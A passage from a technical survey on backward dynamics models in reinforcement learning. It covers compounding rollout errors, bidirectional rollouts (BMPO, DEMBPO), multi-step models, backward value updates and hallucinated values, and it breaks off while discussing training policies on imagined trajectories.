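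The network that gave a single prediction collapsed to an average profile, yet it had the lowest re-simulation error. Unlike a position inside a pillar, an average of smooth starting profiles can apparently still develop into something very close to the observed profile. Running an imagined past forward can therefore expose an impossible average, but it can't show that a model has left out most of the other possible pasts.

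The mixture produced varied profiles, which Thorpe and colleagues describe as consistent with the observation, but its error was about seven times that of the single prediction. The flow offered a better compromise between variety and accuracy. On a different problem, where the present almost fully determined the past, the probabilistic models produced unnecessary variation and were less accurate than the simple network, but they held up better when the researchers added noise to the measurements.

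Other evidence suggests that a method's details can matter as much as its class. Kégl and colleagues found that their flow was not flexible enough in practice to work well on Acrobot with the angle jump, and it scored only 54 per cent even on the version without the jump. But *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Continuous Control* (2025) tested a newer, simple design on 82 tasks and found it competitive with diffusion and flow matching. It beat all those baselines on 15 of 30 offline reinforcement learning tasks. These flows mostly chose actions and did not reconstruct past states, so the result shows only that the 2021 Acrobot score is a poor guide to what flows can do.

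Steering a trained diffusion model's samples to fit a new observation, as several popular methods do, can also lose answers. *Unbiased Diffusion Variational Inversion via Principled Posterior Matching* (2026) found that three of these methods gave nearly identical results when filling in the hidden part of a face, although many different faces would have fitted. Its own method also uses a diffusion model, but it produced varied faces and, in a simpler test, recovered every cluster of answers. A general trajectory generator steered towards a chosen end state could have the same problem and repeatedly return one past when several were possible.

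## How errors grow in a backward rollout

A backward model can make errors even if every state has only one possible predecessor. Its first prediction will be slightly off, and the rollout uses that prediction as the input for the next one, which adds an error of its own. This buildup is called compounding error. It happens partly because the model learned from real states but, after a few steps, receives imagined ones that may resemble nothing in its data. It also depends on the system itself, which can enlarge or shrink a small difference between two states over time.

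*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual estimate for forward rollouts, which comes from adding up the errors. If each prediction adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, and each step multiplies any existing error by at most $L$, then after $H$ steps the error is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and ten steps, the limit is about 0.02 if $L$ is 0.5 and 10.23 if $L$ is 2. If $L$ is 1, the errors simply add up to 0.1.

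Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, varied one factor at a time to find out what makes errors compound. Their main test system was linear, with a setting $\rho$ that determines whether differences between states die out ($\rho$ below 1) or grow ($\rho$ above 1). When $\rho$ was well below 1, the prediction error of their neural networks quickly settled at a steady level. Accuracy fell rapidly as $\rho$ approached 1, and above 1 the errors became too large to plot. Random noise in the system made predictions worse but did not make them diverge faster. The size and depth of the network mattered little, as did the number of state variables when the dynamics were kept comparable.

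These were all forward models, but the result is still worrying for backward ones, because a system that shrinks differences between states as time runs forward stretches them when time is reversed.

### Why direction matters

Suppose friction halves a robot's velocity at every step, so $x' = 0.5x$. If we predict forward from a velocity that is wrong by 0.01, the error also halves at each step and is about 0.00001 after ten steps. Predicting backward doubles the velocity at each step, so the same error grows to 0.01 × 2¹⁰ = 10.24 after ten steps. The backward model here is perfect, and the whole error comes from the 0.01 inaccuracy in the end state.

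Neither direction is easier in general. If the system instead doubles the velocity at every step, so $x' = 2x$, the backward rollout has the advantage because errors halve with each backward step and double with each forward step.

A frictionless pendulum is an intermediate case. If we plot its possible states by position and momentum, a cloud of nearby states can change shape over time, but its area stays the same. Any stretching in one direction comes with squeezing in another, whether time runs forward or backward. In *LeHami*, Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) built this property into a forward model that learns from images. This design also makes each of the model's steps exactly reversible. They ran the model backward from the middle of unseen episodes, using the recorded actions. On two simulated pendulums, one driven by a motor, it recovered earlier angles about as well as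 it predicted later ones and stayed well ahead of chance for up to 20 steps. The same structure prevents the model from following a system with heavy friction, where the area shrinks.

### What a model learns from noisy data

Real systems are rarely as clean as $x' = 0.5x$. Suppose the robot also receives a random push at every step, with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$x' = 0.5x + w, \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

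If the robot runs for a long time, its velocity settles into a stationary distribution with mean 0. The variance $v$ satisfies $v = 0.25v + 1$, so it is 4/3, or about 1.33.

We now have two estimates of the previous velocity. The dynamics alone give $2x'$, with variance 4 because doubling the velocity also doubles the unknown push. This is the answer under a uniform prior. In the data, velocities have mean 0 and variance 4/3. To combine two Gaussian estimates, we weight each by the inverse of its variance, here 1/4 and 3/4. The weights add up to 1, so the combined variance is 1 and the mean is 1/4 × $2x'$ + 3/4 × 0 = $0.5x'$.

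A backward model that fits stationary data therefore halves the velocity at each step back, although inverting the noiseless equation would double it. *Round-Trip Consistency* (Scheinker, 2026) gives the general result for linear systems with many variables. If $A$ is the matrix that moves the state forward and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the states in the data, the best linear reverse map is $\Sigma A^{\top} \Sigma^{-1}$. With a single variable, $\Sigma$ cancels and the reverse map equals the forward one.

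Here is what the two answers look like in a backward rollout from a velocity of 3:

| Steps back | Flat prior | Stationary data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mean 6, variance 4 | mean 1.5, variance 1 |
| 2 | mean 12, variance 20 | mean 0.75, variance 1.25 |
| 3 | mean 24, variance 84 | mean 0.375, variance 1.31 |

The flat prior soon leads to velocities that a robot from this data would practically never reach, such as 24, which is about 21 standard deviations from its average. In the stationary answer, the velocity of 3 comes from a series of pushes that happened to go the same way, which is a far more likely explanation for this robot.

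But after three steps, the stationary answer contains almost no information about where the robot actually was. Without knowing the end state, we would guess a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.33. Knowing that the robot ended at 3 only changes the mean to 0.375 and the variance to 1.31, and an end state of −3 would give nearly the same distribution. The rollout would still look plausible, because each sampled velocity is one the robot often has and each step is possible.

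Model errors do little damage here. If the model is off by 0.01 at every step, halving keeps the total below 0.02. The problem is now lost information, which no improvement to the model can recover, rather than the exploding error of the noiseless example. A policy can still learn from the rollout, because it shows one way the robot could have reached a velocity of 3, but the rollout is not a reliable reconstruction of the robot's actual velocity three steps ago.

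An error curve that levels off does not necessarily mean that the model's predictions are still useful. On Lambert and colleagues' linear systems, a model that always predicted zero did about as well as the neural networks over long horizons. They note that on most simulated tasks, errors levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control.

In Scheinker's experiments with simulated magnetised fluids, the learned model's backward error grew at a rate comparable to its forward error. The fluids lose energy over time, so exact reversal should amplify errors, but a model that learns typical pasts from data need not behave like the exact inverse of the equations. Scheinker still warns that reversing a strongly dissipative system is an ill-posed problem and that very long horizons need separate study.

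### Splitting a rollout in two

Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization (BMPO), by Lai and colleagues, limits compounding errors by starting in the middle of the trajectory and predicting in both directions. A forward model that produces a 20-step trajectory uses its own predictions as input 19 times. If a backward model produces ten steps and a forward model the other ten, both starting from the same real state, no prediction is more than ten steps from real data.

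BMPO adds this idea to MBPO, an earlier method that trains a policy on short forward rollouts from stored real states. It repeats the following procedure:

1. Train the forward and backward models on all real transitions collected so far.
2. Choose the next real action by planning. The agent draws several action sequences from its policy, simulates each in the forward model, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted return.
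3. Pick starting states from the stored data, favouring those with high estimated value. The probability of picking state $s$ is proportional to $e^{\beta V(s)}$, where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger preference.
4. From each starting state, generate $k_1$ steps backward and $k_2$ steps forward.
5. Update the policy on the imagined transitions, and the backward policy on recent real ones.

The policy learns how to reach valuable states from the backward half and what to do next from the forward half. The planning in step 2 happens only during training.

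Lai and colleagues support the design with a bound on how far a policy's return under this scheme, $\eta^{\text{branch}}$, can differ from its real return, $\eta$:

$$|\eta - \eta^{\text{branch}}| \le \frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\max(k_1,k_2)\,\epsilon_m + \frac{\gamma^{k_1+k_2}}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_\pi\right]$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\epsilon_\pi$ bounds the difference between the current policy and the one that gathered the data, and $\epsilon_m$ bounds the one-step error of the models. A single forward rollout of the same total length has the same policy term, but its model term contains $k_1 + k_2$ instead of $\max(k_1, k_2)$. Splitting the rollout into two equally long parts therefore halves the model term.

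The halving assumes that both models have the same error. Without that assumption, the proof gives a weighted average of $k_1\epsilon_{\text{back}}$ and $k_2\epsilon_{\text{for}}$, which can be as large as the greater of the two. When the backward and forward rollouts are equally long, the argument guarantees no advantage if the backward model's error is more than twice the forward model's. The proof also assumes that the backward policy has no error, although BMPO has to learn that policy from data.

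The bound is also limited because it measures error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance does not measure how far apart the predicted values are. In the noiseless friction example, a velocity that is wrong by 0.01 and one that is wrong by 10.24 both count as completely wrong. The bound therefore leaves out the growth in error size that made direction matter in that example.

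### What the BMPO experiments show

Lai and colleagues tested BMPO on six simulated control tasks, where it learned faster than earlier model-based methods and reached better final performance. The advantage was largest on Hopper-NT and Walker2d-NT, versions of a hopping and a walking task in which an episode continues after the robot falls. The extra model requires more computation, and one experiment on the standard Hopper task took about 16 hours, compared with 10 for MBPO.

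Lai and colleagues tested their method on Hopper-NT with individual parts removed. Performance fell slightly without planning, and fell more when they removed either the forward or the backward rollouts. The version with only forward rollouts did even worse than ordinary MBPO. They attribute this to starting from high-value states, which teaches the agent how to act in those states but not how to reach them. The ablation therefore does not isolate the effect of shorter rollouts, because removing the backward model also makes the choice of starting states harmful.

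Other tests on the same task varied the settings:

- Backward length. With the forward length fixed, they tried backward lengths from zero to twice as long. Equal lengths worked best, and both much shorter and much longer backward rollouts hurt.
- Preference for valuable states. A larger $\beta$ helped up to a point, after which the agent saw too few low-value states. Every setting they tried still beat the baseline.
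- Backward policy. Maximum likelihood, which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, worked slightly better late in training than an adversarial method in which a second network tries to tell generated actions from real ones.

Little of this evidence concerns long backward rollouts. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the backward model was much less accurate than the forward model, so Lai and colleagues used a single backward step while the forward rollouts grew to 25 steps. This lowers the factor in the bound only from 26 to 25. They also used one step in each direction on both versions of Walker2d. Errors cannot compound over a single backward step, so any benefit of the backward model on these three tasks must have another source, such as extra training data around valuable states. Only Pendulum, with up to five backward steps, and the two Hopper tasks, with up to 15, used more than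 one.

Lai and colleagues also measured compounding error directly on Pendulum and Hopper-NT. They took real trajectories of $2h$ steps and used the forward model to predict all $2h$ states from the first one. They then started from the middle state and predicted $h$ steps in each direction, using the forward model for later states and the backward model for earlier ones. The average squared error was much lower when they used both models.

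Part of this gain would appear even if the backward model were no better than the forward one. Suppose that the squared error $j$ steps from a real state is $j^2$ in either direction. Over ten steps, the forward rollout has an average squared error of (1 + 4 + … + 100)/10 = 38.5. Two five-step rollouts average 2 × (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25)/10 = 11. The error falls by more than 70 per cent because no prediction is more than five steps from a real state. Two five-step forward rollouts, one from the first state and one from the middle, would have the same average error.

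Comparing a bidirectional rollout with two forward rollouts would have been more informative. A bidirectional rollout has the advantage of giving one continuous trajectory through a real state, while two forward rollouts leave a gap between them. But BMPO's learning algorithm trains on individual transitions, so it gains little from continuity.

The test also gave both models the recorded actions. During training, the backward policy has to generate them, and an unlikely action can send a rollout to a predecessor that the agent would never have come from. Neither the measured error nor the bound includes this effect, so the figures describe the backward model's accuracy when the agent's actions are already known.

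### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short. BMPO does this, and Lindner and colleagues stop at ten steps when they infer a person's goals. But a fixed limit is crude, because the length at which a rollout becomes unreliable varies by task and changes as the models improve.

*Dual-Enhanced Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an adaptive version, DEMBPO, which trains forward and backward models and is meant to use whichever direction accumulates less error. Measuring that error would take a lot of computation, so DEMBPO uses path length as a substitute. It allows $k_1$ steps in one direction and $k_2$ in the other, then keeps the shorter path. The model-error factor in its bound is $\min(k_1, k_2)$.

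Rollout length is a reasonable substitute for accumulated error if errors grow equally fast in both directions, but it can fail badly if they don't. In the friction example, five exact steps backward multiply an error by 32 and six steps forward divide it by 64, yet DEMBPO's rule would choose the backward path because it is shorter. The smaller factor in the bound is also a weaker advantage than it seems, because a forward rollout cut to the same length would have the same factor.

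DEMBPO often learned faster than BMPO and other model-based methods on five simulated robot tasks, though its advantage over the strongest of them varied by task. When training its models, it also penalises large changes from one update to the next. To separate the effects of the two changes, Wang and colleagues removed each in turn on Walker2d, and performance fell both times. They did not test a version with fixed-length bidirectional rollouts, so the experiment suggests that backward rollouts help but cannot show that choosing between directions does.

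Scheinker's method comes closer to measuring the error of an individual rollout. A single network learns to predict in both directions. After a backward rollout, it predicts forward for the same number of steps, and the distance between the state it reaches and the original end state serves as a warning of error. In the fluid simulations, this distance tracked the true error of backward rollouts, so one could stop a rollout when the distance exceeds a chosen limit.

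The round-trip distance can be large even when both models are correct. In the friction example with noise, the correct backward model takes 3 to an average of 0.375 in three steps, and the correct forward model then takes 0.375 to about 0.05. The round trip misses its starting point by almost 3. Here the check detects a loss of information, which is still a good reason to stop if the aim is to recover what happened.

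### Predicting several steps at once

Another approach is to avoid feeding predictions back into the model. *Any-step Dynamics Model Improves Future Predictions for Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a forward model, ADM, to take a state and a sequence of actions and directly predict the state at the end of the sequence. On recorded data from simulated robots, ADM's error stayed low over 100 steps, while the errors of two models that predict step by step grew exponentially beyond a certain length. The paper also used BMPO as a baseline. On Humanoid, the hardest task, the agent trained with ADM matched the final performance of a strong model-free method after 150,000 steps, while BMPO was not close to that level after 300,000.

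*ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to complete episodes of 1,000 steps. Its network encodes the starting state once, updates that encoding with each action, and decodes a predicted state from it whenever one is needed. The network takes a predicted state as its new starting state only after a fixed number of steps. If that number is eight, this happens 124 times in an episode, compared with 999 times for a one-step model.

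The difference appears in the scores of policies learned from fixed datasets. On 12 simulated robot tasks, *ADM-v2* reports an average score of 87.6 with full-length rollouts, where 100 is expert level. An ensemble of one-step models scored 70.3 with short rollouts but only 36.5 with full-length ones. The original ADM's score also fell, from 81.0 to 56.4. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) has a similar aim and models actions and their results in blocks.

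All of these multi-step results come from forward models, so the long-horizon accuracy of ADM-v2 is not evidence that a backward version would do equally well. Some related methods do work in reverse. Schroecker and colleagues' model predicts a distant predecessor directly, and *BiTrajDiff* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate sequences of states before and after a given one. An inverse dynamics model then fills in the actions, so *BiTrajDiff* needs no backward policy.

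A backward model that jumps several steps at once could avoid the errors that come from reusing predictions, but it could not restore information that the end state no longer contains. In the friction example with noise, a perfect model that jumps back three steps from a velocity of 3 would predict an earlier velocity with a mean of 0.375 and a variance of 1.31, the same as the step-by-step rollout.

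## Updating value estimates from imagined predecessors

A backward rollout can help an agent estimate values even when it is a poor record of where the robot was. Updating the estimate for cell 3 requires correctly predicting that a robot moving right from cell 3 reaches cell 4, even if the robot came from a different cell this time.

### One backward update

Suppose all estimates in the corridor start at zero and the robot moves from cell 4 into the dock for the first time. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 1, ordinary Q-learning raises the estimate for moving right from cell 4 to 1. The agent can then make a backward planning update, in a form close to the one Chelu and colleagues describe:

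1. Take a real state $s$ whose value has just changed (cell 4).
2. Draw a previous state $\tilde{s}$ and action $\tilde{a}$ from the backward model (cell 3, "right").
3. Predict the reward $\tilde{r}$ for that move with a learned reward model (0).
4. Move the estimate for the predecessor towards that reward plus the discounted value of the real state:

$$Q(\tilde{s},\tilde{a}) \leftarrow Q(\tilde{s},\tilde{a}) + \alpha \left[ \tilde{r} + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s,a) - Q(\tilde{s},\tilde{a}) \right]$$

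The estimate for moving right from cell 3 becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, without the robot having to drive from 3 to 4 again. The agent can also update all predecessors instead of drawing one, each in proportion to its probability under the model.

Chelu and colleagues found that, in a maze, an agent that also used Q-learning did better when it planned backward from the state it had just left than from the one it had just entered. In the corridor, planning backward from the dock would lead only to cell 4, which Q-learning has already updated. When they switched Q-learning off, the state just entered became the better starting point, because planning then had to make the update that Q-learning would have made.

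### Why model errors may do less harm

van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, argue that this kind of update is less sensitive to model error than forward planning. Suppose again that a wall stands beyond cell 7, but the model has generalised from the other cells and predicts moves to and from a "cell 8". No robot ever visits cell 8, so the agent's estimates there still have their arbitrary starting value, say 5.

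A forward model with this error predicts that moving right from cell 7 leads to cell 8, so the agent raises its estimate for that move to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The correct value is 0.81, for bumping into the wall and then driving back to the dock. Because the estimate is too high, the robot will keep driving into the wall. A backward model with the same error predicts that a robot that has just moved left into cell 7 came from cell 8. The agent then changes its estimate for moving left from cell 8, but it will never use that estimate.

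This protection works only if the error produces a state that doesn't exist. If the backward model wrongly returns cell 2 as the predecessor of cell 5, the robot raises its estimate for moving right from cell 2, a cell it does visit. A forward model that predicted a jump from cell 2 to cell 5 would cause the same mistake.

van Hasselt and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of four connected rooms with a fixed goal and random starting positions. They compared Q-learning on transitions from a forward model, from a backward model and from replay of real transitions. Backward planning learned faster than forward planning, both when moves always worked and when the agent had a 20 per cent chance of moving to a random neighbouring cell instead.

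The details support the argument less clearly. When moves always worked, forward planning eventually matched replay, while backward planning ended up slightly worse, perhaps because its model was slow to forget the agent's early policies. With random moves, forward planning never reached the best policy, but van Hasselt and colleagues suspect this was because their forward model sampled the next state and the reward independently, producing impossible combinations. Both models were tables of the grid's cells, so most of their errors were presumably wrong links between real cells, which harm forward and backward planning equally.

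Replay is the baseline that any model has to beat. If an agent imagines steps only from states it has visited, even a perfect model of its recorded transitions adds no information to the records. On 26 Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues compared a replay agent with SimPLe, an earlier system that learned entirely inside a forward model. After about 100,000 interactions with each game, the replay agent scored higher in 17 of them, despite training on only 3.2 million replayed transitions compared with SimPLe's 15.2 million imagined ones. They did not try a backward model on Atari.

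### How imagined values reach real states

An agent that stores its values in a table can change one state's value without affecting any other. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so updating the value of an imagined state can also change the values of real ones.

An example from van Hasselt and colleagues shows how this can make value estimates diverge. An agent estimates the values of two states as $w$ and $2w$, with a single weight $w$. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0. Suppose $w$ is 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent only updates the first state towards the second. The target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the agent raises $w$, which raises the value of the second state and therefore the next target. With a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ grows by about 10 per cent per update, without limit.

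They present this as a danger of forward planning, but the arithmetic is the same if the first state is an imagined predecessor and the second is real. Updates to the nonexistent predecessor would then inflate the real state's value. Frequent direct updates to the real state would prevent this, and van Hasselt and colleagues stress that values that can diverge in theory often don't in practice.

Using the backward model repeatedly can cause this error more directly. Suppose the model has returned cell 8 as a predecessor of cell 7, and the agent then uses it to generate a predecessor of cell 8. The model could plausibly return cell 7, with a move to the right. The one-step update moves the estimate for that move towards 0.9 times the highest estimate in cell 8. That highest estimate is still 5, so the target is 4.5, the same error that the forward model caused.

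The values an agent assigns to simulated states can be arbitrary, and Aminmansour and colleagues call such values hallucinated. Their hallucinated value hypothesis is that planning harms an agent's policy when it updates the values of real states towards those of simulated ones. This can happen even when the simulated states are possible, because the agent's value for a state it rarely visits can be almost as arbitrary as its value for an impossible one.

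Their remedy is to update every state in a backward rollout towards the real state where the rollout began. For a predecessor $n$ steps back from the real state $s_0$, the target is

$$\tilde{r}_{-n} + \gamma\,\tilde{r}_{-n+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\tilde{r}_{-1} + \gamma^n \max_a Q(s_0, a)$$

where $\tilde{r}_{-n}$ is the predicted reward for the first move from that predecessor. In the rollout from cell 7 to cell 8 and back to cell 7, the target for moving right becomes 0.81 times the value of cell 7, or about 0.73. This is slightly below the correct 0.81, but the arbitrary 5 no longer affects it. The agent relies more on its predicted rewards in exchange.

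Aminmansour and colleagues compared four versions of Dyna, which differ in the direction of the model and the length of the update:

| Version | State whose value changes | State that supplies the target value | Can a real state move towards an imagined value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, one-step | The state before the newest prediction | The newest prediction | Yes |
| Forward, multi-step | The real state where the rollout began | The newest prediction | Yes |
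| Backward, one-step | The newest predecessor | The state one step later | Yes, if the agent uses the model repeatedly |
| Backward, multi-step | The newest predecessor | The real state where the rollout began | No |

They also tested one-step backward planning in which the agent predicts predecessors only for real states, never for imagined ones. This version avoids hallucinated values but doesn't use multi-step updates, so it helps show which of the two features matters.

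Multi-step updates pose a problem for Q-learning because they sum the rewards from the imagined actions, while Q-learning tries to estimate the return from the best ones. Aminmansour and colleagues therefore ended each rollout at the first action that differed from the one the agent currently rated highest. In a backward rollout, they kept the differing action, since the update estimates its value, and went no further back. Most rollouts in their grid-world tests were no more than two steps long, so the results provide little evidence about long ones.

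### BorderWorld and three standard tasks

BorderWorld is a 42 × 42 grid in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the centre. The agent can never enter the cells along the edge. Aminmansour and colleagues took a perfect model of this world and added false moves into these border cells. They also started every value at 1, so the border cells had high values that the agent could not correct by visiting those cells.

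Each agent took 250,000 steps, with one round of planning per step, and the results are averages over 30 runs. The three versions that can update real states towards imagined values improved slightly at first and then levelled off. After 100,000 steps, they still had high values for the real cells along the border, and the agents went there instead of to the goal. Multi-step backward planning and the version without repeated model use avoided this and collected far more reward.

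BorderWorld shows that hallucinated values can make an agent fail, but its designers built in both the model error and the misleading values. Aminmansour and colleagues therefore tested neural-network models learned from data on three standard tasks. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, in PuddleWorld it crosses a plane while avoiding puddles, and in Catcher it moves a paddle to catch falling objects. They compared each version with plain Q-learning, using 30 runs per setting and the best of ten learning rates.

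With models trained in advance, multi-step backward planning gave the best results overall. The other three main versions did worse than plain Q-learning on Catcher and PuddleWorld. These agents make all the usual Q-learning updates as well as the planned ones, so the planning must have hurt their performance. On CartPole, only the multi-step forward version failed to beat Q-learning.

One-step backward planning did well on CartPole and Catcher but worse than Q-learning on PuddleWorld. Aminmansour and colleagues suggest that it spreads values too slowly for a task where values have to spread a long way. Slow spreading could explain a small benefit over Q-learning, but not a worse result, because the agent makes the Q-learning updates anyway. The updates to imagined states probably also damaged the values of real states, perhaps through the features shared between them. If so, avoiding hallucinated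 targets isn't enough to stop backward planning from harming value estimates.

When the models were retrained every 32 steps during learning, multi-step backward planning remained ahead on Catcher and PuddleWorld, but the versions were closer together on CartPole. Retraining generally helped the forward versions more than the backward ones.

To test repeated model use, the experiments varied a setting $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The agent extends the most promising rollouts first, and it multiplies a rollout's priority by $\beta$ for each time that rollout has already used the model. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a rollout that has used the model three times has an eighth of its original priority. With $\beta$ at 0, the agent never extends an imagined step. For models trained in advance, multi-step backward planning with an intermediate $\beta$ scored best on each of the three tasks. With retrained models,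 some good results depended on a single setting. For example, one-step forward planning did well on CartPole at $\beta = 0$ and very poorly at every other value.

These experiments support the hypothesis, though the evidence from the standard tasks is indirect. On those tasks, Aminmansour and colleagues compared the agents' rewards and did not count how often an update moved a real state's value towards an unreliable one. They acknowledge that hallucinated values are hard to measure directly. Multi-step updates also carry reward information back faster, which could account for part of the advantage.

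### Funnels and fans

Even with perfect models, whether forward or backward planning works better depends on the environment. Chelu and colleagues showed this with two artificial chains in which the agent estimates values but makes no decisions. In one chain, 500 states lead to 50, which lead to 5 final states. In the other, 5 states lead to 50, which lead to 500 final states. Both chains have random transition probabilities and final rewards drawn from a bell curve centred on 10.

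Backward planning gave more accurate values in the chain that narrows from 500 states to 5, and forward planning did so in the chain that widens. Further experiments used two-level chains in which 500, 50 or 5 states lead to 5, or 5 states lead to 50 or 500. As the chains went from narrowing to widening, the advantage shifted from backward to forward planning. This happened with both learned and true models, so model error cannot be the whole explanation.

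In a narrowing chain, many states lead to each outcome, so when the agent learns something new about an outcome, it can correct its estimates for many earlier states at once. Each of those states has few possible outcomes, so the corrections are mostly consistent. In a widening chain, a single state may lead to hundreds of outcomes, and its value is an average over all of them. A forward model can calculate that average in one update, whereas a backward update moves the estimate towards only one outcome, so the agent needs many backward updates to approximate the average.

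Chelu and colleagues also varied the randomness in a maze of 48 cells with a reward at the goal. In one version, the agent moved to a random neighbouring cell half the time, which hurt backward planning less than forward planning. In two others, moves always worked, but the goal gave its reward of 1 only half the time or a tenth of the time. Backward planning found good routes faster than forward planning with these random rewards, although even the backward models were not accurate enough when the reward came only a tenth of the time.

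Backward planning coped well with random moves in the maze but badly with the widening chain. This is probably because a random move in the maze leads to one of at most four neighbouring cells, which tend to have similar values, while one state in the chain can lead to hundreds of outcomes with unrelated rewards. A wide spread of outcomes is therefore a bigger problem for backward planning than randomness itself.

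### Searching backward with a model that is given

An agent that has a forward model can also search backward without learning a backward model. *Backward Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Yildiz, Yel and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to find situations from which a controller, such as a self-driving car's software, could end up in an accident. A forward search from ordinary situations would rarely reach an accident.

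The car cannot see what another driver intends, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the world. The method starts from the accident and builds a tree of earlier beliefs:

1. Sample an observation that the car could have received on arriving at the current belief.
2. Choose an action that the car could have taken just before.
3. Use linear programming to find earlier beliefs in which the car's policy would choose that action, and which the action and observation would turn into the current belief as nearly as possible.
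4. Sample one of these earlier beliefs and repeat from there.

Finally, the method runs each branch forward again to calculate the probability that its observations would occur and lead to the accident.

All of this requires the policy and the probabilities of every transition and observation. In a test on an 8 × 8 grid, Yildiz and colleagues set those probabilities themselves, so that moves succeeded 70 per cent of the time and the agent observed its position correctly 90 per cent of the time. For a car at a road junction, they estimated the probabilities from 100,000 scenarios in a simple driving simulator. The "given" model in the junction test was therefore learned from data too, and any guarantee applies to that model and not to real traffic.

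The probability calculated for a belief in the tree is provably a lower bound on the true probability of reaching the final state. The tree contains only some of the observation sequences that lead there, and the missing ones can only raise the true probability. The search's estimates also provably approach their correct values as the number of simulations grows. However, the calculation assumes that each earlier belief leads exactly to the next one, which the linear program doesn't always achieve. Compared with 100,000 forward simulations per belief that followed the same sequences, the calculated probabilities on the grid had a median error below 1.5 percentage points at every depth up to ten steps.

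The calculated risk is a lower bound, so although it can reveal danger, a low value doesn't establish safety. Yildiz and colleagues retrained the grid agent on the dangerous beliefs they had found. For beliefs ten steps before an undesired cell, the average calculated risk fell from 4.84 to 0.00 per cent. They say that lowering the bound guarantees that the true risk does not rise, but the bound could fall from 5 to 1 per cent while the true risk rises from 6 to 10 per cent through sequences that the tree has missed.

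The method also doesn't estimate how often the car reaches each dangerous belief. A belief with a 20 per cent risk of a crash appears in the tree even if the car almost never reaches it. So the tree shows which beliefs could lead to a crash, and roughly how likely a crash would be from each one, but not how an actual crash came about.

### What a value update needs

When each move always has the same result, the agent can update its value estimates from any possible predecessor, as long as the predicted reward is right. If the robot reached cell 4 from cell 3, but the backward model returns cell 5 (the dock) and a move to the left, the robot still learns the correct value of moving left from the dock.

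If an action can have several results, their proportions also matter. Suppose an action in state $x$ leads half the time to a state worth 0 and half the time to one worth 20. Ignoring discounting, the action is worth 10. If the agent plans backward from both states equally often, but the model gives $x$ and this action a probability of 0.3 as the origin of the first state and 0.9 as the origin of the second, the estimate settles at (0.3 × 0 + 0.9 × 20) / 1.2 = 15 instead of 10.

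The policy dependence of backward models need not cause this bias. If the model fits its training data and backward simulation starts from states as often as they occur in that data, the agent will update $(s, a)$ towards $s'$ with frequency $d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,p(s' \mid s, a)$, the numerator in Bayes' rule. For a given $s$ and $a$, only the last factor depends on the outcome $s'$, so the outcomes get the right relative weights even if an old policy generated the data. An agent that starts more often from high-value states, as BMPO does, can give good outcomes too much weight. Prioritized sweeping avoids this problem because it uses predecessors only to decide which values to recalculate, and then averages over all the recorded outcomes.

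An average predecessor is not enough, even for the simplest value functions. In the pillar example, the robot came from −1 or +1 with equal probability. Suppose the agent estimates the value of position $x$ as $wx$, and that both predecessors have the same target value $G$. The average of the two correct updates to $w$ is proportional to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(G + w)(-1) + (G - w)(+1)\right] = -w$$

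This moves $w$ towards zero, which is correct because the two sides are equally good. An update at the average position, 0, leaves $w$ unchanged, so the agent learns nothing. Chelu and colleagues show that a backward model for linear value functions also has to predict the average products of the predecessor's features, along with a matching reward term. A forward model only needs to predict the average next state, because the next state affects only the target.

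They also propose training a backward model specifically to update values. The model would learn to produce the same value updates as real transitions do, rather than to match recorded predecessors. In the extreme case, it would output only the update, with no predecessor. They left most of this idea for later work, but it shows that a backward model could give an agent accurate values without describing where the robot had been.

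## Training a policy on imagined trajectories that end in chosen states

An agent can also learn how to behave directly from backward rollouts by treating them as experience. If the robot has reached the dock only a few times, backward rollouts from the dock give it more routes to learn from without any more driving. Methods of this kind share a procedure:

1. Choose an end state worth reaching.
2. Generate backward rollouts from it.
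3. Put each rollout in forward order, so that it becomes a list of states and the actions taken in them. Some methods also add predicted rewards.
4. Train the policy on these steps, usually together with real ones.

The last step can be imitation or reinforcement learning, which are sensitive to different errors. In an earlier example, the imagined robot moved left from cell 4 to cell 3, then right through cell 4 into the dock. A policy that imitates this rollout learns to move left from cell 4 as often as right. A Q-learning agent learns that moving left from cell 4 is worth 0.81 and moving right is worth 1, so it moves right. Imitation copies poor imagined actions even if the model is perfect. Q-learning can distinguish good actions from bad ones, but only if the model correctly predicts where each action leads and what reward it earns.

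### High-value states

Goyal and colleagues use imitation to train the policy on imagined trajectories. Their agent learns with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and saves its best trajectories. It trains a model on these trajectories to predict the previous state and action jointly, uses the model to generate rollouts backward from a high-value state, and then adjusts its policy to make the imagined actions more likely. If the agent estimates values, it starts the rollouts from the saved states with the highest estimates; otherwise, it starts from states where it received a high reward. In some maze experiments, a separate network called Goal GAN generated end states of suitable difficulty for the agent's current skill.

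Imitation makes sense here because of the training data. A backward model trained on everything the agent has done would reproduce its detours and bad habits. Goyal and colleagues use only the trajectories with the highest returns, so the model approximates

$$p(\tau \mid R > L)$$

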